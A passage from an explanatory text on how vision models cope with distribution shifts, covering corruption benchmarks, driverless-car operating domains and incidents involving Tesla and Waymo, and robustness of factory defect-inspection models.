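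This is strong evidence against treating an ImageNet-C score as a measure of general reliability. It is much weaker evidence about real fog or dust. The seven natural shifts include new backgrounds, unusual viewpoints and changes between video frames, and it is hard to see why training on noise should help a network recognise a chair from behind. Mintun and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results: robustness should carry over from an artificial change to a real one if the two look alike, and probably won't otherwise. They didn't test this on real photographs.

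Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked whether a better choice of artificial corruptions would predict robustness to natural shifts more accurately. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups according to whether training on one made models more robust to another. The groups included blurs, lighting changes and changes of position. Across 21 models, the mean correlation between robustness to two corruptions was 0.67 when they came from the same group and 0.10 when they came from different groups.

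They then assembled thousands of small benchmarks from these groups and measured how well each predicted the drop in accuracy on five natural datasets.

| Benchmark | Mean correlation with natural shifts |
|---|---|
| 6 corruptions from 2 groups | 0.668 |
| 6 corruptions from 6 groups | 0.716 |
| 12 corruptions from 6 groups | 0.740 |
| 18 corruptions from 6 groups | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.702 |

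A benchmark of six corruptions, one from each group, predicts better than one with three from each of two groups, and slightly better than ImageNet-C, which has 15 corruptions. Balance between groups also matters, since the correlation for benchmarks of 12 corruptions fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680 when the researchers swapped corruptions so that some groups dominated.

These correlations look much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, but Laugros and colleagues use the raw drop in accuracy, without removing the part that clean accuracy predicts. Some of their correlation may therefore only reflect that better models do better on everything. They also used far fewer models. Broader benchmarks weren't always better, since ImageNet-C predicted results on ImageNetV2 more accurately than they did (0.857 against 0.785). The results support the conclusion that, among benchmarks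 with the same number of corruptions, those with a more varied selection are usually more informative.

### What a finite test can show

A sceptic can object that no finite test shows anything about an unlimited set of corruptions, because however many a network withstands, there could always be another that makes it fail.

If the test corruptions were a random sample of those that will affect the camera's pictures, ordinary statistics could limit the share that would defeat the network. If that share were 26%, the chance of the network passing all ten tests would be $0.74^{10}$, or about 5%, so a tester who saw ten passes could be 95% confident that the share is no higher than 26%. With 15 passes the limit is 18%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 passes. Adding pictures doesn't lower the limit, because 50,000 pictures under ten corruptions are still a sample of only ten corruptions.

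Real tests fall short of even this, because researchers use the corruptions they can think of and program instead of a random sample. Testing on several similar corruptions also provides less evidence than testing on the same number of different ones, since a network that copes with one kind of noise will often cope with another. The sceptic is right that a perfect score on a held-out set doesn't guarantee that the model will cope with the oil film.

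But a test can provide evidence without providing a guarantee. Kang and colleagues say that their benchmark gives no "exhaustive guarantee" over all conceivable attacks, and defend it as a varied test of attacks that the defence hasn't seen. Failing such a test can reveal that a defence is narrow, as when ten unfamiliar corruptions showed that most of Patch Gaussian's apparent robustness was specific to ImageNet-C. Success is stronger evidence when the test is unlike the training, because this rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the network had trained on something similar. The remaining gains from AugMix and DeepAugment are therefore good evidence of some general robustness, though not of how much accuracy a model will lose on the next corruption.

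For the belt camera, the engineers could ask a colleague who took no part in the training to choose the final test corruptions, with at most one or two from any group and several strengths of each. They should report the worst result next to the average, since the average would hide a poor result on a single corruption such as inverse sparkles. If the network fails on glare and they retrain it to cope, glare becomes a known corruption, and they will need a test the network hasn't seen to support their next claim about unnamed ones.

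## Autonomous vehicles and the conditions they must handle

The belt camera's engineers can shield the lamp, fix the distance to the parts and slow the belt down. A company that runs driverless cars has far less control over what its sensors receive. It can't prevent rain, low sun, road dirt or every camera failure, and the places and people around the car keep changing. A cyclist may be carrying a ladder, or a road crew may have closed a lane overnight. But the company decides where and when its cars drive, which largely determines the range of conditions they must handle.

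### Conditions that arrive together

Rain is the main thing that wets a camera lens, so the two conditions often occur together. Suppose it rains during 10% of driving hours, there is water on the lens during 6%, and half of all rainy hours leave drops on it. Rain and a wet lens then coincide in 5% of hours, more than eight times the 0.6% expected if they were unrelated. Rain also darkens the sky and makes the road reflect headlights. A test plan that treats these conditions as independent would therefore give too little weight to some of the most damaging combinations.

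The number of combinations of conditions grows quickly. There are 360 combinations of six kinds of weather (clear, rain, fog, snow, dust and standing water), four kinds of light (day, low sun, dusk and night), three lens states (clean, wet and dirty) and five kinds of place (freeway, city street, rural road, car park and roadworks). This count excludes differences in severity, sensor faults and other road users.

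Some combinations include deliberate interference. In one experiment in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), the car approached an altered stop sign in severe sun glare. Several detection models run on the same scene disagreed during most of the stretch in which the car had to recognise the sign. Another experiment combined an altered sign with severe fog and low light. A developer who tests attacks and weather separately would miss both cases.

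### Restricting where and when the car drives

A company can shorten the list by keeping its cars away from some conditions. The remaining conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD), a term from SAE J3016, the vehicle industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation. ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives a common structure for describing an ODD. Its categories are scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the vehicle's own speed).

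In California the domain has legal force. A manufacturer has to state it when applying to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the manufacturer can't extend its territory until the DMV approves the change.

The domains differ widely. The table shows five from the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025). WeRide and Zoox had permission to test without a safety driver but not to deploy their vehicles, while the other three companies could deploy theirs.

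| Company | Places | Time | Weather | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Freeways and highways in and between several large cities | Daytime | No flooded highways, snowstorms, or heavy fog, smoke or dust | 40 mph |
| WeRide | San Jose and Santa Clara | Daytime | Clear, cloudy or light rain | 50 mph |
| Nuro | Two counties | Any | Light rain, light to moderate fog | 25–35 mph |
| Zoox | Foster City and part of San Francisco | Any | Clear, light rain and fog | 40–45 mph |
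| Waymo | Much of the Bay Area and Los Angeles | Any | All rain, fog and other conditions | All speeds |

Restrictions like those on Mercedes-Benz remove most of the 360 combinations. A company that drives only on freeways, in daylight, and in clear weather, rain or light fog has to handle three kinds of weather, two of light (day and low sun) and two of place, because freeways also have roadworks. All three lens states still apply, since a clean lens can get dirty on any road, so 36 combinations remain.

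Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities and has the widest domain of the five. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes the domain that the California DMV approved in November 2025. That domain covers every type of road that a taxi or delivery vehicle can use, every speed limit, every hour of the day, and all rain and fog. The main exclusion is widespread snow or ice on the road. An earlier DMV approval limited Waymo to parts of two counties and to roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, and allowed it to drive in rain but only in light fog.

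A promise to handle "all fog" sounds reckless, but Waymo adds that its cars tend to slow down as fog thickens. A car that travels at speed $v$, takes $t$ seconds to react and then brakes at a rate $a$ covers a distance of

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops. Suppose the sensors can see 60 metres ahead and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road. If it reacts in half a second, it can stop in time from 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph. If it first has to alert a human driver who needs 3 seconds, the limit drops to 13 metres per second, or about 29 mph. When the sensors can see almost nothing, the car has to stop altogether, and a car standing on a freeway in fog creates a new danger.

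Waymo's domain is incomplete as a threat model. It doesn't specify severities in physical units, limits on combinations of conditions, or how much loss of performance is tolerated. Waymo also reserves the right to restrict its cars further at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather. This is sensible for safety, but the range of conditions allowed on a given evening can then be narrower than the published one. An outsider who sees a car fail can't always tell whether the company meant it to be driving in those conditions, which makes Waymo's claim harder to refute.

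### Known and unknown scenarios

Even a precise domain doesn't show how well the car performs inside it. ISO 21448, a standard from 2022 on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that can arise when no part has broken. A camera may be in perfect order, for example, and still miss a pedestrian in fog. (A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a dead camera.) ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely:

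| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Moderate rain, which the car handled well in tests | Ice on the road, on which the car skidded in tests |
| Unknown | An unusual vehicle that nobody thought of, but which the car would avoid | A reflection that nobody thought of, and which the car would mistake for a clear lane |

Developers can deal with a known unsafe scenario by improving the car or by excluding the scenario from the car's operating domain. They have to find an unknown one before they can do either, so they search through long test drives, randomised simulations and incident reports.

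The standard calls for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low. It doesn't require developers to show that no unknown unsafe scenarios remain, since nobody could do that.

Testers can estimate roughly how incomplete their list of unusual events is. Suppose they have logged 400 such events, 60 of which were the only event of their kind. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is about 60/400, or 15%. The figure depends on how finely the testers sort events into kinds. It also assumes that future events will come from the same mix as past ones, which is doubtful when a company opens in a new city.

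### Measuring the effect of bad conditions

Benchmarks help with the known part of the list. An early one for driving, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019), applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to three sets of pictures, including one of city streets. Standard object detectors kept only 30–60% of their original performance.

*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) introduces RoboBEV, a benchmark built around problems more specific to cars. The paper tests 33 models that combine information from sensors around a car into a single view from above. Thirty use only cameras, and three also use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The eight corruptions are brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, coarse colours, missing cameras and missing frames,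 each at three severities. For missing cameras, the mildest severity removes two of the car's six cameras and the strongest removes five.

The main task was to detect surrounding objects in three dimensions. The score, called NDS, runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects the model finds with how accurately it estimates their position, size, direction and speed. The resilience rate for corruption $i$ is the average share of the clean score that a model keeps over the three severities $l$:

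$$RR_i=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}\mathrm{NDS}_{i,l}}{3\,\mathrm{NDS}_{\text{clean}}}$$

The table shows this rate for four of the camera-only models.

| Condition | DETR3D | BEVFormer (base) | BEVerse (tiny) | SOLOFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Missing cameras | 68% | 61% | 68% | 71% |
| Missing frames | 62% | 58% | 65% | 64% |
| Motion blur | 63% | 52% | 57% | 68% |
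| Darkness | 66% | 49% | 13% | 49% |
| Fog | 93% | 79% | 60% | 83% |
| Snow | 45% | 36% | 14% | 26% |

These results show that the choice of model can depend on where it will be used. In fog, SOLOFusion scores about 0.45 and DETR3D 0.39. In snow the order reverses, with about 0.14 for SOLOFusion and 0.19 for DETR3D. An operator in a foggy city without snow would prefer SOLOFusion, while one in a snowy city might prefer DETR3D, despite its much lower clean score. Neither model scores high enough in snow to be safe on its own. The small losses in fog depend on how thick the researchers made the fog, so they don't show that cameras cope well with fog in general.

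A model with a higher clean score doesn't always score higher in bad conditions. Sparse4D had the best clean score of the camera models that Xie and colleagues compared, at 0.54. Under the corruptions, it kept only 55% of its clean score on average, while DETR3D kept 71%, and both averaged about 0.30.

Training on the simulated corruptions improved BEVFormer's score in snow from 0.19 to 0.38 and under motion blur from 0.27 to 0.40, but with missing cameras only from 0.32 to 0.33. A network can learn to use a poor image, but a camera that is off provides none. Pre-training another model to fill in hidden parts of its input helped more, raising its score with missing cameras from 0.23 to 0.28.

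Training on simulated corruptions also helped with real darkness, but not nearly enough. A model trained only on daytime recordings scored 0.39 by day and 0.09 at night. Adding simulated corruptions to its training raised the night score to 0.12, still less than a third of the daytime score, so real night recordings are hard to replace.

RoboBEV mostly changes whole pictures, but mud or a raindrop may cover only part of one. *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2025) tested how such partial damage affects 15 models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. Models based on transformers coped well with natural damage but were very vulnerable to attacks on part of the picture. Older convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern. A company that chose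 its model by testing it with mud could therefore choose one that is easy to attack.

### Using several kinds of sensor

Different sensors fail in different conditions. Darkness ruins camera pictures but hardly affects lidar, which supplies its own light. In RoboBEV's simulated darkness, a camera-only version of the BEVFusion model scored 0.11, while the version with cameras and lidar scored 0.68.

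But a model trained on two sensors may depend too much on one of them. The table compares BEVFusion trained on both sensors with versions trained on only one. Xie and colleagues simulated a lidar failure by keeping only the lidar points from the 90 degrees in front of the car, because the models that use both sensors scored zero without any points.

| Sensors working during the test | Trained on both | Trained on the working sensor only |
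|---|---|---|
| Cameras and lidar | 0.71 | – |
| Lidar only | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Cameras, with lidar only in front | 0.33 | 0.41 |

When most of the lidar fails, the version trained on both sensors does worse than one that has never used lidar, even though it still receives some lidar points from the front. Poor camera images can also reduce performance. In darkness, the combined version scored 0.68, slightly below the lidar-only version's 0.69.

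Adding sensors therefore works best if the car can identify which ones are reliable. A simple remedy would be to keep a camera-only model in reserve and switch to it when the lidar fails. This is the design with specialists and a selector described earlier, and selection is easy here because the car's electronics can usually detect a dead sensor. It is harder to decide when a working camera has become unreliable. The benchmark also doesn't test the combined models in fog or snow, because these disturb lidar as well, so lidar's advantage in the dark may not carry over to bad weather.

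### Noticing that conditions are too bad

A limited domain protects people only if the car stays inside it. In draft rules, the California DMV (2025) proposed requiring manufacturers to certify that their vehicles can't drive autonomously outside their declared domain. A car can enforce limits on place and time with a map and a clock, but to enforce limits on weather it needs a monitor that checks whether its sensors still work well enough.

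Measuring how unusual a picture looks isn't enough. Xie and colleagues found that motion blur barely changed the distribution of pixel values but greatly reduced performance, while extra brightness shifted it a lot and did comparatively little harm. A monitor that tracked pixel values would flag the brightness and miss the blur. Disagreement between several models, as with the altered stop sign in glare, is a more direct sign of trouble, but the models may also all make the same mistake.

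When a condition is rare, most alarms for it can also be false. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one minute out of 1,000, and a monitor catches 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary ones. In 1,000 minutes it will raise about 10 false alarms and one real one, so only about 9% of its alarms will be genuine. Drivers will soon learn to ignore it. If the engineers make the monitor less sensitive, it will miss more dangerous minutes.

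The clearest real case of a monitoring problem involves Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver has to supervise it. It has used only cameras since Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021. Tesla also introduced software then to detect when the cameras' view is too poor.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either didn't detect that common conditions had impaired the cameras or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla has since changed the detection software, but by its own analysis the new version might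 have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

In March 2026 the agency moved to a more detailed stage of the investigation, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). It has not yet decided whether the software is defective. It suspects there were more than nine crashes, because limitations in Tesla's data made some hard to identify.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, in effect asks for a threat model. It asks which conditions reduce the software's ability to see the road, in which of these the software stays on, in which it hands control to the driver, and which it can't recognise at all. It also asks for detection distances in fog, smoke and glare, and for physical measures of severity, such as visibility range. The investigation covers only conditions that the car can't clear for itself, which excludes ordinary rain and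 darkness because the car has wipers and headlights.

The letter also shows why it's hard to say whether the crashes happened in conditions Tesla says FSD can handle. Tesla requires supervision at all times, but it has also publicly claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". By that claim, glare and dust were among those conditions. The main failure under investigation is in detecting when the cameras can no longer pick up the road, because a driver who doesn't know this has happened has no reason to take over.

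Tesla may have faced the problem of false alarms described above. NHTSA asks about changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the software miss more real hazards. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the warning about degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime. False alarms annoy drivers less when the warning is less noticeable, but drivers are then more likely to overlook a real one.

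### Flooded roads

A car can also detect a dangerous condition and respond badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

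Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, on the day of the accident, it changed its maps and weather rules to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Since the company had to exclude these conditions after the accident, they had presumably been inside the approved range before. The monitor worked in this case, but the car responded wrongly to what it had detected.

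This approach follows ISO 21448's guidance for handling known dangerous scenarios, and it took hours, whereas retraining might have taken months. But it depends on predicting where floods will occur, and it doesn't make the car any better at dealing with one. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when NHTSA received the report in May.

In November, several Waymo taxis couldn't get through flooded streets in San Francisco during a storm. They caused traffic jams, and Waymo temporarily suspended its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo's published domain for California includes all rain and doesn't exclude floods, so this was another failure inside the stated range. Mercedes-Benz's domain, by contrast, excludes flooded highways.

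Five days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before the next storm. ABC Audio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) lists the company's reasons as severe storm forecasts, exceptionally high tides and official safety advice. A forecast gives hours of warning, whereas a camera may detect deep water only a few seconds before the car reaches it. However, the suspension also leaves people without a service in weather that the published domain covers. A customer or regulator who wants to know what the cars can do should therefore ask how often the company suspends service, as well as what the domain includes.

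### When stopping causes problems

A driverless car outside its limits is supposed to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. This may mean pulling over, stopping in its lane or driving slowly to a safer place, depending on where it is and what still works. Stopping in the lane may be sensible on a quiet street but dangerous on a freeway, and a car with failed cameras may not be able to find the edge of the road to pull over.

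The factory's engineers can stop the belt without much harm, but stopped cars get in other people's way. The danger is greatest when many cars leave their domain at once, as when a storm or a power cut affects a whole fleet. When Waymo applied to expand to San Diego, the city's public transport authority raised the concern that stalled cars would block streets and tram tracks, and pointed to a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

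The California Public Utilities Commission dismissed the protest because such questions of policy and road safety were outside the application's scope. But its staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during large disruptions, and the company described its incident teams and how it keeps riders informed. A complete threat model would also limit how many cars may stop at once and how long each may block a road.

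### A clear view of a road that has changed

Autonomous vehicles can also fail for reasons other than poor images. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a different freeway. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the California DMV banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

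Freeways were part of Waymo's approved domain, so these failures were also inside the range. It isn't clear whether the cars failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and then chose the wrong path, but blur and fog don't seem to have been the problem. The closure made it wrong to use a lane that had previously been correct. As with the factory's stricter quality rule, the relation between input and answer had changed, at least for a system that relies partly on maps and past driving patterns.

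Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had stopped its freeway trips in May because of construction zones. In June it filed a recall that described more than a dozen incidents in these zones, and it resumed the trips later in the year. So construction zones were a known unsafe scenario that Waymo removed from the conditions its cars had to handle and then put back too early. After the November ban, it also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other cities.

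Waymo defends its record by claiming 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if correct, that figure is an average over all conditions. Suppose roadworks account for 0.1% of a fleet's miles and the cars crash there ten times as often as elsewhere. The overall crash rate would then be less than 1% higher than if roadworks were as safe as other roads. The cars could be much safer than human drivers overall and still be too dangerous near a road crew. The DMV has set a narrower test for lifting the ban, which requires Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

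### Adding snow to the range

Snow is the main condition that Waymo still excludes from driverless operation in California. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company plans to add it, and begins by dividing snow into more specific conditions, since a light dusting, a whiteout, slush and hidden ice cause different problems. Falling snow corrupts the picture. Ice may hardly change the picture, but it makes the tyres slip, so the car has to drive differently even if it recognises every object correctly.

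Waymo's preparation combines most of the defences described above. Heaters and automatic cleaning keep the sensors clear, and radar and lidar supplement the cameras. The software distinguishes between snow, slush, ice and normal road, and reduces speed and braking force when it detects poor grip. The company has driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, practised skids on closed tracks and simulated events too rare to wait for, such as the snowfall that hit New Orleans in early 2025. This is Waymo's own account and includes no failure rates, so it is better evidence of what the company tests than of how well the cars perform.

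Waymo has come closer to choosing the range of conditions in advance for snow than it did for floods and roadworks. It identified snow as a condition, excluded it from the operating domain and started testing in it before carrying passengers in it. However, the service may have to stop whenever enough snow settles. That is a reasonable limitation in San Francisco, where snow is very rare, but a much more serious one in Denver or Detroit.

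Regulators also have to decide how much testing a wider domain requires. The California DMV's draft rules would require 50,000 miles of driverless testing within the intended domain before deployment. If a company included snow in its domain and 1% of those miles were on snow-covered roads, it would meet the requirement with only 500 miles of driving on snow. A separate minimum for each difficult condition would prevent a company from meeting the requirement almost entirely in good weather.

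## A single factory line and the conditions it must handle

The belt camera hangs in an enclosure that keeps out daylight, at a fixed distance from the one product that passes below it. The line's engineers can often change the conditions instead of preparing the model for them. *PIAD* (2025), which presents a dataset of objects photographed in varying poses and light, describes controlled lighting and a fixed pose as precautions. Without them, changes in the light make defects harder to locate.

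Some variation remains even in a good enclosure. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, say that manufacturing conditions are generally stable, but that lamps age, stray light gets in, and the part's position, the camera's angle and the focus can change.

### Measuring, simulating or removing each shift

The engineers have three options for each likely shift, and they will usually need to measure it whichever they choose.

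| Shift | Measure | Simulate | Remove or reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing lamp | Brightness of a grey tile in the corner of every picture | Darken the pictures and add noise | Raise the lamp's current or replace it on schedule |
| Dirty lens | Marks on a picture of a plain white card | Overlay marks from old card pictures | Blow air across the lens and wipe it regularly |
| Vibration blur | Width of a sharp printed edge in the picture | Average neighbouring pixels | Stiffen the mount or use a shorter flash |
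| Part position | Distance from the part to the edge of the picture | Shift and rotate the pictures | Add guide rails or a tray |
| New material batch | Brightness and gloss of sample parts | Hard to simulate, so photograph real samples | Set tighter limits for the supplier |

Blur is often the easiest corruption to remove. The belt moves at 600 mm/s, so an exposure of 2 milliseconds produces 6 pixels of blur. A flash of 0.2 milliseconds in a dark enclosure would cut this to 0.6 pixels, although the light would have to be ten times as bright. Vibration adds much less blur than the belt's motion. A camera that shakes by 0.1 mm to either side, 50 times a second, moves at up to 31 mm/s, which adds only about 0.3 pixels in 2 milliseconds.

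A change of equipment can also hide defects. *ISP-AD* (2025) describes the inspection of screen-printed products, where most scratches in the transparent top layer show up only under brightfield light, which reflects directly into the camera. Printing faults show up under darkfield light, which reaches the camera only if something scatters it, and pinholes need light from behind. A factory that moves a lamp to remove glare might therefore stop seeing scratches, so it should test the new position on parts with known defects.

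### Changing the object instead of the model

A factory can also alter the things its cameras look at. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, give the example of a factory robot that has to recognise components in unfamiliar poses or through a noisy camera. An attacker searches for a change $\delta$ to the input that makes the model fail. Salman and colleagues search for one that helps it:

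$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of changes the designer can make, such as the possible designs of a printed sticker. For each category, the designer starts with a random pattern and places it on training pictures at random positions and angles. They then repeatedly adjust its colours to lower the loss, without changing the model.

A sticker covering 5% of the picture raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points across the ImageNet-C corruptions, although neither the model nor the sticker had been prepared for them. With printed stickers on real objects, a standard network recognised a toy racing car in 83% of poses, up from 22% without the sticker, and a coffee pot in 56%, up from 39%. These percentages are consistent with only 18 poses per object, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

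The stickers work by giving the model the correct label. They suit a robot that sorts components, because the factory knows which component it is labelling. But nobody knows in advance which parts will have scratches, so the factory can't know where to put a "defective" sticker. For the belt camera, the engineers could instead print a pattern on the tray to help the software locate the part, or choose a surface finish on which scratches stand out. Salman and colleagues note that the method also requires the designer to be able to calculate how changes to the object affect the model's loss, directly or through a simulator.

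### How inspection models cope with changed lighting

Factories have many pictures of good parts and few of defective ones, and can't list every possible defect before production starts. Many inspection models therefore train only on good parts and flag anything that looks different. Researchers call this anomaly detection.

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of such models with eight inspection tasks and more than 8,000 pictures of objects such as cans, fabric, rice and sheet metal. *SuperAD* (2025), an entry in a contest based on the dataset, lists the lighting conditions as regular, too dark, too bright and with extra light sources. All the training pictures and one hidden test set have regular lighting. Another hidden test set shows the same scenes as the first under a mixture of regular and new lighting. MVTec, the machine-vision company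 behind the dataset, keeps the correct answers for both test sets on its server.

The main score, F1, measures how well the model marks defective pixels by combining the share of marked pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that the model marks.

| Method | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| ISVL, winner of the 2025 contest | 53.8% | 51.4% |
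| SuperADD, 2026 | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The older methods, MSFlow and EfficientAD, lost about half their score or more, while the newer two lost 2 to 3 points. Heckler-Kram and colleagues partly credit large pre-trained networks and extensive augmentation for the contest entries' improvement. The mixed set also includes some regular lighting, so the loss under new lighting alone is probably larger.

*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes the most accurate of the four methods. It uses a pre-trained network to calculate features for small patches of good pictures, and stores a varied selection of those features. In a new picture, it flags patches whose features are far from all the stored ones. To prepare for changes in lighting, Roming and colleagues multiply the pixel values of the training pictures by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2. The belt camera's lamp can fall to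 60% of its rated output, so the line's engineers would need a wider range.

An average over eight products is a poor guide to how a model will perform on the one product a single line handles. Between regular and mixed lighting, SuperADD's score hardly changed for rice (73.8% to 74.3%), but fell from 26.4% to 18.4% for wall plugs and from 11.6% to 0.4% for cans. In the public test set, the defects on the cans are barely visible even to people.

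Whether the lighting becomes darker or brighter also matters. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reported the two conditions separately for two versions of another inspection model. Overly dark lighting lowered the score for separating good pictures from defective ones by 2.6 and 4.0 points, while overly bright lighting raised it by about 1 point. The gains are probably not meaningful, because each product had only 15 defective pictures and at most 12 good ones per condition. Still, the result suggests checking first for a fading lamp.

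### Evidence beyond lighting

Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025) argue in *Robust AD* that artificial corruptions often miss the complexity of real changes, so they photographed products under changed conditions. The table shows the results for PatchCore, an earlier method that also stores features of good parts. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defective part as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, and guessing gives 50%.

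| Change | Circuit boards | Metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 87.9% |
| Lighting | 73.9% | 96.6% |
| Position | 67.2% | 89.5% |
| Rotation | 68.5% | 88.3% |
| Shadows | 46.7% | – |

The kinds of change that ruined inspection of circuit boards did not harm inspection of metal parts, so a factory can't copy its list of dangerous changes from another product. Two other methods scored only 10.4% and 20.2% on circuit boards under changed lighting. They usually rated good boards as more suspicious than defective ones, perhaps because the lighting differed between the two groups of pictures.

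*Robust AD* also reports that four artificial corruptions lowered PatchCore's score by only about 1 point on average on an older dataset, which seems to confirm that artificial tests are too easy. But simulated drift caused much larger drops in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the car-parts maker Valeo and at Intel. On three datasets, two of them from real production, PatchCore's score fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and that of another method, RD4AD, fell from 90.7% to 48.6%. Real changes of light, background and camera angle in pictures of engine blades lowered the two methods' scores by only 1.6 and 3.7 points.

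Severity probably explains much of this disagreement. For the simulated drift, *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* lists brightness changes of up to 50% either way, heavy shadows and rotations of up to 5 degrees, with one or two alterations per picture. The engineers can tell whether a simulation is too mild or too harsh only by measuring their own line.

A model can also have a high AUROC and still perform poorly for the factory. Baitieva and colleagues therefore report the share of good parts that a model passes when the factory allows it to miss 2% of the defective ones. On one set of production images, PatchCore had an AUROC of 88.0% but passed only 16.5% of the good parts, even without drift. A line making 10,000 good parts a day would send 8,350 of them to a human inspector. The best model in the comparison passed 27.6%.

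### Corruptions that look like defects

Inspection models detect small differences from normal, so they are also sensitive to dust, shadows and new lighting. Baitieva and colleagues show heatmaps in which models mark defects on flawless parts after such changes. Some of these changes look like defects, which complicates the obvious remedy of training the model to ignore them.

A fibre lying on a steel part, for example, can look exactly like a scratch. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 parts have scratches and 30 have fibres, and the engineers label the parts with fibres as good. A network that can't tell the two apart makes 20 errors if it passes all 50 parts and 30 if it rejects them all. Training for the lowest error rate will therefore teach it to pass every scratched part. This is a case of the excessive invariance described earlier.

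Cleaning the parts works better. If an air jet removes 90% of the fibres, only 3 parts in 1,000 still have them. Rejecting every part with a dark line then causes 3 errors instead of 20, so the same training teaches the network to catch the scratches.

Dirt on the lens is easier to identify because it stays in the same place in the picture while the parts move past. A scratch moves with the part, so two pictures of the part at different points on the belt are enough to tell them apart. Dirt on the part also moves with it, so the two pictures can't distinguish it from a scratch. *Pseudo vs. True Defect Classification in Printed Circuits Boards using Wavelet Features* (2013) calls dust and light oxidation on circuit boards "pseudo defects" and says the boards may be fit for sale after cleaning. A station could likewise send doubtful parts for cleaning and photograph them again.

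Some recent methods try to separate defects from changes in imaging conditions by how much of the picture each affects. *Renormaly* (2026) simulates changes in lighting, camera response and background, and records the directions in which they move the model's features. It then corrects only for the typical movement in these directions across the whole picture, because removing all movement in them would also remove evidence of any defect that moved the features the same way. A dim lamp changes nearly every patch, but a scratch changes only the patches it covers, so the correction leaves the scratch's local contrast intact.

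This should work well for the lamp but not for every problem on the line. A speck of dust covers a small area, as a scratch does, so the model would still flag it. A thin film of rust over the whole part would be more dangerous, because the method could treat it as a change in lighting and correct for it.

*ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) found a similar problem in practice. Its method splits the differences between a new picture and stored pictures of good parts into broad patterns and isolated patches, and treats the broad patterns as a possible shift in conditions. Real defects also contain broad patterns, so filtering them out can make defects harder to detect and locate. Engineers who add such a filter should test it on defective parts as well as on good parts under changed lighting.

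### When the range stops being narrow

The list of shifts is short only while the line stays the same. A new steel supplier may use a different rolling process that leaves fine parallel marks on good parts. A second line may have a different camera and a lamp at a slightly different angle. If the factory starts making the part with an extra hole, every good new part will differ from every stored picture of the old one.

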